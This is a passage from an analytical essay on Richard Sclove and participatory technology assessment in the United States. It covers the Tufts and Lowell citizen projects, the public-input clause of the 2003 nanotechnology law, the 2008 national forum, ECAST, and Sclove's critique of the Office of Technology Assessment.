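| Had learned "some" or "a lot" about telecommunications | 9 |
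| Had learned about the policy process and citizens' role in it | 9 |
| Were dissatisfied with the final report | 5 |
| Felt more able to influence policy | 4 |

Some who thought panels could rebuild trust said they would do so only if the government listened. One panellist complained that the report contained "no real solutions", and another that they had rushed the writing. All these figures are self-reports collected months later. Nobody tested the panellists' knowledge before and after, and people who have given seven days to a project may be inclined to think well of it.

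Few people outside the panel heard about it. A severe snowstorm had just hit Boston and kept a *New York Times* reporter away. A local television station and the *Globe* covered the press conference. By comparison, the British conference, which had a full-time press officer and 18 months to prepare, had generated 128 press reports.

Sclove concluded that the panel had decisively proved wrong the sceptics who had told him that Americans were too apathetic, too badly educated and too diverse for a method invented in Denmark. An OTA project director had insisted that the agency had tried to involve ordinary citizens but that they refused. Yet all 15 panellists attended both weekends and the forum, and Sclove thought their questions were sometimes more technical than the experts' testimony.

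The evidence supports Sclove on the narrow point, since a mixed group of Americans, some of them new to computers, studied a technical subject, questioned specialists and agreed on a statement. But the students had to make about 1,000 calls to find nine of the panellists, and the staff acknowledged that their selection probably favoured civic-minded people. The panel therefore doesn't show that most Americans would want to take part. No one tested Sclove's claim that the panellists came to know more about telecommunications than the average member of Congress who votes on it.

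Sclove also considered the panel strong evidence for democratising American science and technology decisions in general. That conclusion requires evidence that decision-makers will use the advice, or that their decisions improve when they do, and Guston found neither in his interviews. The organisers had made some progress towards their first goal, showing that Americans could deliberate as successfully as Europeans, but they had not made the process part of policymaking.

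Guston still called the panel a success as a demonstration, but he warned that once organisers had proved the concept, to continue without seeking influence would be "a cruel hoax on the participants". He wanted future panels to have official sponsors, narrower topics and more time to write. However, a sponsor with a decision to make will want an answer to its own question, and the Tufts panellists had valued other questions more. Sclove's remedies mostly concerned money and staff. He estimated that a national panel would cost $300,000 to $500,000.

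### The Lowell scenario workshop

A citizens' panel determines who will judge a technology but not what they will look for, and the Tufts panel dealt with only one field. In *Democracy and Technology*, Sclove had urged people to consider technologies in combination and to ask how they affect democratic structure. His project for the National Science Foundation, described on Grantome, tried to get citizens to do both. He hoped it would offer a practical alternative to cost-benefit analysis and similar economic methods.

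He began with the scenario workshop, which the Danish Board of Technology had introduced in 1991 to help towns become more environmentally sustainable. UMass Lowell's *Scenario Workshop Project* explains that participants start with four scenarios, each describing the everyday life of an imaginary family 20 years in the future. They criticise the scenarios and use them to develop a vision for their own community. Then they identify the legal, economic, technical or cultural barriers to that vision and draw up a plan to overcome them. A family's day involves heating, transport, food, water and rubbish, so the participants have to think about many technologies at once.

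The American version took place in April 2002 in Lowell, Massachusetts, under the title "In the Community's Hands: Planning for a Sustainable Lowell". The Loka Institute organised it with two centres at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. Seventy residents took part over two days. Unlike the Tufts panellists, they included technical experts and representatives of business, government and citizens' groups.

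The organisers added several steps to the European procedure. Participants used a list of questions, which Sclove had derived from the design criteria in his book, to evaluate the experts' scenarios and then their own visions and plans. Dane Netherton of the university helped put the questions into everyday language and gave each one an example. The list, as Sclove later printed it, has 18 questions under five headings:

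| Heading | What participants considered | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social relations | Contact with other people, forming groups, exposure to other cultures, opportunities for disadvantaged people, the distribution of power | Large factories made it easy for workers to form unions and bowling teams |
| Personal growth and social learning | Careers and talents, burdens on people's time, readiness to act as citizens, chances to learn and share ideas | Home recycling helps the environment but takes time |
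| Governance | State or federal involvement, harm to other places, responsiveness of institutions, civil rights | A city that builds an international airport comes under federal regulation |
| Social sustainability | Diversity of the local economy, freedom to change course, exposure to sabotage, effects on peace and on democracy abroad | Detroit depended on cars and suffered when foreign competition came |
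| Unplanned consequences | Problems that would arise if the whole scenario came true | None |

Most of the questions ask whether a technology would affect some part of community life, and leave participants to decide whether the effect is good. This partly answers the objection that Sclove wanted to decide in advance what a democratic society should look like. The participants also evaluated the questions after using them. But some of the examples encourage a particular answer. The one on citizenship describes suburbanites who commute, watch television indoors at night and may feel little responsibility to their neighbours.

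Eighteen questions were too many for one person in two days, so each participant took one, or at most two, and everyone considered the last question. As a result, a person looking at the local economy might not be looking at civil rights. When a plan did well on one question and badly on another, the group had to work out the trade-off in discussion, and the list includes no rule for doing so.

Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar, has argued that assessing the social effects of many technologies together is impossibly complex. Sclove replied that scenario workshops had already shown it could be done. The Lowell workshop is good evidence that residents can discuss combinations of technologies and plan with them in mind. But nobody could have known in 2002 whether the residents had correctly predicted the effects on a family's life 20 years later.

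The workshop had closer ties to government than the Tufts panel did. Lowell's mayor hosted a press conference at city hall where the participants presented their conclusions, and the mayor and the city's planners said they were eager to use them. Sclove's account, which he based partly on his own recollections and files, doesn't name any plan or budget that the city changed as a result.

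## From the 2003 nanotechnology law to a national assessment network

No federal agency had to read the conclusions of the Tufts panel or the Lowell workshop. The Loka Institute saw a chance to change that in 2003, when Congress was writing a law to coordinate federal research on nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. The institute campaigned for the law to include citizens' panels.

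### The nanotechnology campaign

Congress had its own reasons to worry about the public. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $116 million in 1997 to $770 million in 2003. *Contradictory intent* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) described policymakers' fears that the United States would lose an international race and that nanotechnology would meet the kind of public resistance that had hurt genetically modified crops.

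On 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on the social implications of nanotechnology. Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Loka Institute's president, called for wider public deliberation, such as through citizens' panels. Until then the House bill had referred only vaguely to public outreach. The Loka Institute's *Urge Senate to Democratize Nanotech* (2003), an email alert, credits his testimony with arousing interest in panels. The institute and the International Center for Technology Assessment, an advocacy group, followed up with phone calls and visits to congressional staff.

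Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, then proposed an amendment that would have required the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, the programme's central staff, to organise at least one citizens' panel every 18 months, and would have funded the panels. House Republicans preferred to mention panels and consensus conferences as possible forms of public discussion without requiring any. The House passed the bill with that compromise.

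The institute wanted the Senate to go further. On 17 June, two days before the Senate Commerce Committee planned to finish its own version, the alert asked readers to phone or fax their senators and press for a mandate. It listed the 22 states with a senator on the committee. The alert was far more practical than Sclove's 1997 alert on patents, but it left supporters very little time.

Only the institute's own account connects its lobbying with the House language. The institute also acknowledged that House leaders wanted to avoid another backlash like the one against genetically modified foods, and this concern may have influenced the language as much as the phone calls did.

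The blog Technopolis reported that the clause was criticized in Congress, partly on the grounds that citizen participation in technology assessment had not been effective. In the summer, the blog's author heard that the Senate had cut the clause. According to the legislative history of the U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), the full Senate did not vote until 18 November. The text of the bill it passed includes the clause, so if the clause had been cut, it was restored before the vote. The House agreed two days later, and the bill became law on 3 December.

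### What the law requires

In the Act, the U.S. Congress told the national nanotechnology programme to bring in public input through "regular and ongoing public discussions". It listed citizens' panels, consensus conferences and educational events as examples, to be used "as appropriate". The Act therefore requires public discussions but not panels, so an agency could argue that a series of educational events was enough. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years and reserved none of it for panels.

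A later clause, more favourable to the institute's cause, requires the council overseeing the programme to "take into consideration" any recommendations from the public discussions, along with the views of its expert advisers, universities and industry. This duty is weak, since officials can consider advice and then ignore it, but no one in government had been under any such duty to the Tufts panel.

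The paragraph that mentions citizens' panels also lists concerns for the programme to consider, including the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Another section ordered a one-time study of responsible development, which was to include artificial intelligence. Fisher and Mahajan traced the concern to Bill Joy, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who warned in 2000 that superior artificial intelligence or self-replicating robots could threaten human survival.

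Fisher and Mahajan saw a contradiction in the Act, because Congress wanted the programme both to speed nanotechnology to market and to integrate research on social concerns into the technical work. They thought the second instruction could mark a radical shift in policy, since it allowed social concerns to influence the research itself. But officials also had a commercial motive. Six days after the signing, Philip Bond, a Commerce Department undersecretary, recommended dealing with ethical and social issues early "as a business proposition". An agency that wants to prevent resistance may convene a panel to reassure people rather than to ask their advice.

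Sclove saw another weakness in the clause, because the National Institutes of Health still used the name "consensus conference" for its meetings of experts, and another agency could do the same. *Technopolis* nevertheless described the clause as probably a first in American lawmaking.

The Act's funding authorisations for agencies ended with the 2008 fiscal year, but many of its provisions have no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The clause on panels is still in the U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2023), the text as amended through December 2022.

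### The 2008 forum and World Wide Views

The National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, organised by university researchers, was the first national participatory technology assessment in the United States. Its subject was human enhancement, meaning the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to give people radically greater abilities. Sclove described the forum in his 2010 report.

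The 74 participants came from six states, and the organisers chose them to reflect the population of their regions. Everyone received a 61-page background paper. Each group met in person for one weekend at the start of the month and another at the end. In between, all six groups took part in nine two-hour online sessions, where they typed questions to experts and agreed on a common set of questions for the final weekend.

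The share of participants who expected the benefits of enhancement to exceed the risks fell from 82 per cent before the forum to 66 per cent afterwards. All six groups had significant concerns about whether government regulation would be effective, and five gave treating disease a higher priority than research on enhancement. The change in opinion is better evidence than the Tufts panellists' recollections months later, because the organisers compared views before and after the forum. The comparison doesn't show whether the background paper, the experts or the discussion changed people's minds.

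The organisers presented the findings at a congressional briefing. Sclove saw signs that the findings may have influenced a 2009 Senate bill to renew the nanotechnology programme. The bill called for "deliberative public input in decision-making processes", so any influence would have been on the rules for consulting the public, not on any decision about enhancement.

In 2009 Sclove advised the global secretariat of a much larger project, World Wide Views on Global Warming. According to CSPO, the Danish Board of Technology coordinated the project, and the US coordinator was Rick Worthington of Pomona College, who was also affiliated with the Loka Institute. On 26 September about 4,000 people met at 44 sites in 38 countries. They read the same information in their own languages, discussed it for a day, and voted on identical questions about the climate negotiations due in Copenhagen that December.

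The two projects involved different compromises. World Wide Views cost about $3.5 million, or $900 a participant, but gave people only one day. The 2008 forum cost about $500,000, or $6,700 a participant, and gave them six days in person as well as the online sessions. Voting on fixed questions makes it easy to compare countries, but it leaves participants less of the freedom to define the issue that the Tufts panellists had valued.

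### The institute after Sclove

Sclove directed the Loka Institute for thirteen years, according to the notes to Metacast's 2023 podcast *Richard Sclove, "Escaping Maya's Palace"*. By the time of the nanotechnology campaign, the institute had an office on Pennsylvania Avenue in Washington, a few minutes from the Capitol. In 2007 it had a new national coordinator, Nilesh Chatterjee, according to On the Wilder Side. That year the institute described itself as a research, advocacy and training institute that worked with community organisations and government agencies.

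In 2010 the Loka Institute helped found ECAST, the Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network. Sclove was by then a senior fellow of the institute, and ECAST (2012) still listed him under the institute's name in a December report. It is unclear whether the institute is active today.

### Why Sclove did not want the old OTA back

Sclove wrote *Reinventing Technology Assessment* for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institution in Washington. He considered the OTA's reports rigorous and good value for money, and thought the country was worse off without them, but he opposed simply reopening the agency.

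One of Sclove's complaints was that the OTA claimed to be neutral. He argued that deciding which effects of a technology to study is always a judgement about values. The OTA routinely looked at efficiency, economic growth, health and national security, values so common among Washington policy analysts that they passed for objectivity. It almost never examined how a technology would affect the conditions for democracy. Sclove wanted assessors to state their values openly, not to remove them from the analysis, and to examine a subject from several points of view where people strongly disagree.

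He thought that consulting experts who disagree would not be enough, because experts on opposite sides tend to have similar incomes and education and a common interest in research funding. He also suspected that they unconsciously play down ethical questions, on which they have no special authority. That suspicion is difficult to test, and he supported it mainly with examples from public controversies, such as those over nuclear power and hazardous waste.

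The OTA also tended to study one kind of technology at a time. Of the 41 studies and reports it published in 1994, Sclove counted only one that dealt reasonably fully with how several kinds interact. The OTA paid little attention to how one person's choice alters the next person's. For example, a homeowner might do without a power mower to avoid the noise. Once the neighbours have bought theirs, the noise is there anyway, so the homeowner may as well buy one for the convenience, and the street ends up louder than anyone wanted.

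Some members of Congress had complained that the agency was too slow, since a typical report took two years. Participatory projects usually take 2 to 12 months, but comparing these times favors the panels, because they rely on background papers by experts and write much shorter reports.

Sclove's main complaint was that the OTA had no way to find out what informed laypeople thought. Its former staff often answered that it was already participatory, because it put representatives of industry and public interest groups on its advisory panels. Sclove asked readers to imagine such a panel studying cars and air conditioning before they became common. The consumer advocate would ask about price and safety, the trade unionist about jobs, the environmentalist about pollution and the estate agents' representative about zoning. Nobody would have the job of asking whether neighbours would stop talking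 to one another. The example is hypothetical and concerns an effect that already worried Sclove, but it identifies a real gap, because some interests matter a little to almost everyone and have no organisation to represent them.

His best evidence that laypeople can fill the gap came from a 2006 consensus conference in Boston on biomonitoring, the measurement of chemicals in people's bodies. The 15 panellists, who included a truck driver and a manager from a drug company, made at least two recommendations that experts had apparently not made before. They wanted the law to keep people's results out of their medical records unless the people tested gave permission, and they suggested using the data to encourage companies to develop less toxic chemicals. California used the panel's statement in workshops on designing its own biomonitoring programme.

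Sclove wanted one institution to do both expert and lay-panel assessment, so that experts could inform the panels and then investigate ideas the panels raised. For example, a lay panel can propose using biomonitoring data to encourage safer chemistry, but experts would have to work out whether companies would respond.

### A network outside Congress

Sclove considered two options for where to place the new institution. One was an agency of Congress, which would have public standing and could time its studies to fit the legislative calendar. The legal obstacle was small, because Congress had defunded the OTA in 1995 without repealing the law that created it.

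Political opposition was a much larger obstacle. In 2001 Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, found 87 co-sponsors for a bill to restore the OTA's funding, but it failed without getting a hearing. In 2004 he tried to give $30 million for technology assessment to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The House rejected the proposal by 252 to 115, with 56 Democrats voting against it. Holt tried again in 2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers, and failed. Opponents argued that Congress could already get advice from the GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies. Congress had asked the GAO in 2008 to make technology assessment a permanent function, but the GAO was planning only one or two studies a year, less than a tenth of the OTA's output.

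Sclove therefore preferred an independent network, at least in the short run. Universities would develop and evaluate methods, science museums would host the public, and policy organisations would deal with decision-makers. The network could start without a vote in Congress, choose its own subjects and experiment without fear of losing an appropriation. Maynard (2010) reported the plan in *Power to the people* on 28 April, the day the Wilson Center published the report. The founding partners were the Wilson Center, the Museum of Science in Boston, the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes at Arizona State University, the website ScienceCheerleader and the Loka Institute.

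Creating an independent network was a sensible choice after fifteen years of failure in Congress, but such a network has to find a sponsor or an audience for each new project. Guston had wanted later panels to have official sponsors. Sclove admitted that the network might have to work harder than a congressional agency to get its results considered. He hoped that members of Congress would watch its panels and eventually want their own.

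### Is Europe a natural experiment?

Sclove compared the United States, which closed the OTA in 1995, with Europe, where a dozen countries and the European Parliament had technology assessment agencies. In a later article of the same title, he put the number of European agencies at 18. He called the contrast "something of a natural experiment" and concluded that assessment had made a difference, at least arguably for the better. He credited assessment with a role in Europe's planning for climate change, its growth in green technology, its caution about genetically modified food and its decision to regulate chemicals in groups instead of one at a time.

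A natural experiment requires two groups that would probably have developed in the same way without the treatment. Europe and the United States do not meet that condition because they differ in their party systems, courts, energy prices and attitudes to regulation, any of which could explain the policies on Sclove's list. Countries that already favoured caution may also have been more likely to set up assessment agencies.

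Sclove's own history of the car weakens his argument. He pointed out that European countries built a better balance of cars, public transport and bicycle lanes than the United States did, and that no assessment agencies existed when the American road system took shape. Some of the differences between Europe and the United States are therefore older than the institutions he credited. He also chose outcomes he approved of, and someone who considers Europe's caution about modified crops a serious mistake would see the same evidence as a warning.

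A fairer test would compare European countries before and after they set up an agency with similar countries that did not. Tracing individual decisions would also help. Sclove had one promising case, much narrower than a claim about two continents, that connects a panel with a company's decision. After a Danish panel in 1992 objected to redesigning animals to withstand factory farming but supported genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases, the biotechnology company Novo Nordisk re-evaluated its research strategy.

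### Objections to citizens' panels

Some members of Congress worried that panels would usurp their authority. Sclove answered that the panels only give advice, and that politicians who meet lobbyists every day have little to fear from a group of well-informed citizens. Others thought panels redundant, since Congress already holds public hearings. Sclove replied, convincingly, that hearings mostly give a voice to experts and organised groups, as his count of committee witnesses had suggested.

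Sclove was less convincing about who takes part in consensus conferences. After angry crowds disrupted town meetings on health care in August 2009, he assured readers that this could not happen to a consensus conference because participants "do not self-select" and organisers choose them at random. Yet elsewhere in the report he acknowledged that Danish panellists are volunteers and not a random sample. A facilitator and a fixed programme do protect a panel from disruption, but they don't make 15 volunteers representative of a country. Organisers can balance a panel by age, sex, race and education, but they can't easily correct for the volunteers' interest in public affairs.

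Sclove estimated that a consensus conference with 24 Americans in one place would cost $400,000 to $800,000, a little over half the price of an OTA study. He called participatory assessment a smart investment, partly because other countries kept doing more of it. But by then the Danes had given up consensus conferences as too expensive, and he had no figure for the savings from a citizens' panel to compare with the savings from OTA studies.

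Lack of influence is the most serious objection, and Sclove's own survey supports it. He counted at least 16 American projects since 1997, most with no ties to a government body that made policy. He treated this as a reason to build a permanent institution. A critic could reply that officials had thirteen years to ask for panels and seldom did. The projects can't settle the matter, because hardly any tested what happens when a decision-maker asks for a panel's advice and promises to consider it.

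### ECAST and Sclove since 2010

In a late 2012 presentation, ECAST called that year's World Wide Views on Biodiversity its most significant project so far. It later ran a citizens' forum on NASA's asteroid programme, which produced a report in 2015. That forum came closer to Guston's advice than the Tufts panel had, because it dealt with a single agency's plans. The projects and publications on ECAST's *Rick Worthington* page also cover climate and energy, the oceans and genetically engineered algae. Recent posts there discuss carbon removal, and the contact address is at Arizona State University.

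Congress has relied on the GAO for expert assessments. In 2019 the GAO set up a separate science and technology team, which was still publishing assessments in 2025. Sclove had suggested in 2010 that ECAST could concentrate on citizen participation if the GAO expanded its expert work.

Sclove moved towards psychology and spiritual practice. According to CSPO, he became director of strategic planning at the Mind and Life Institute, which the Dalai Lama co-founded. Twenty-five years after *Democracy and Technology*, Beth Simone Noveck interviewed him about the book and asked him to look ahead another 25 years. The interview's abstract quotes his old slogan, "No innovation without participation", and notes that the book long preceded the debate about AI ethics.

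Sclove's next book, *Escaping Maya's Palace*, interprets an ancient Indian tale from the *Mahabharata* in which a young king gambles away his kingdom. He sees the tale as a clue to a distortion in psychological and spiritual growth that, he argues, contributes to addiction, social alienation, authoritarian populism and environmental catastrophe. In 1995 he had looked for the causes of such problems mainly in technologies and the institutions that choose them.
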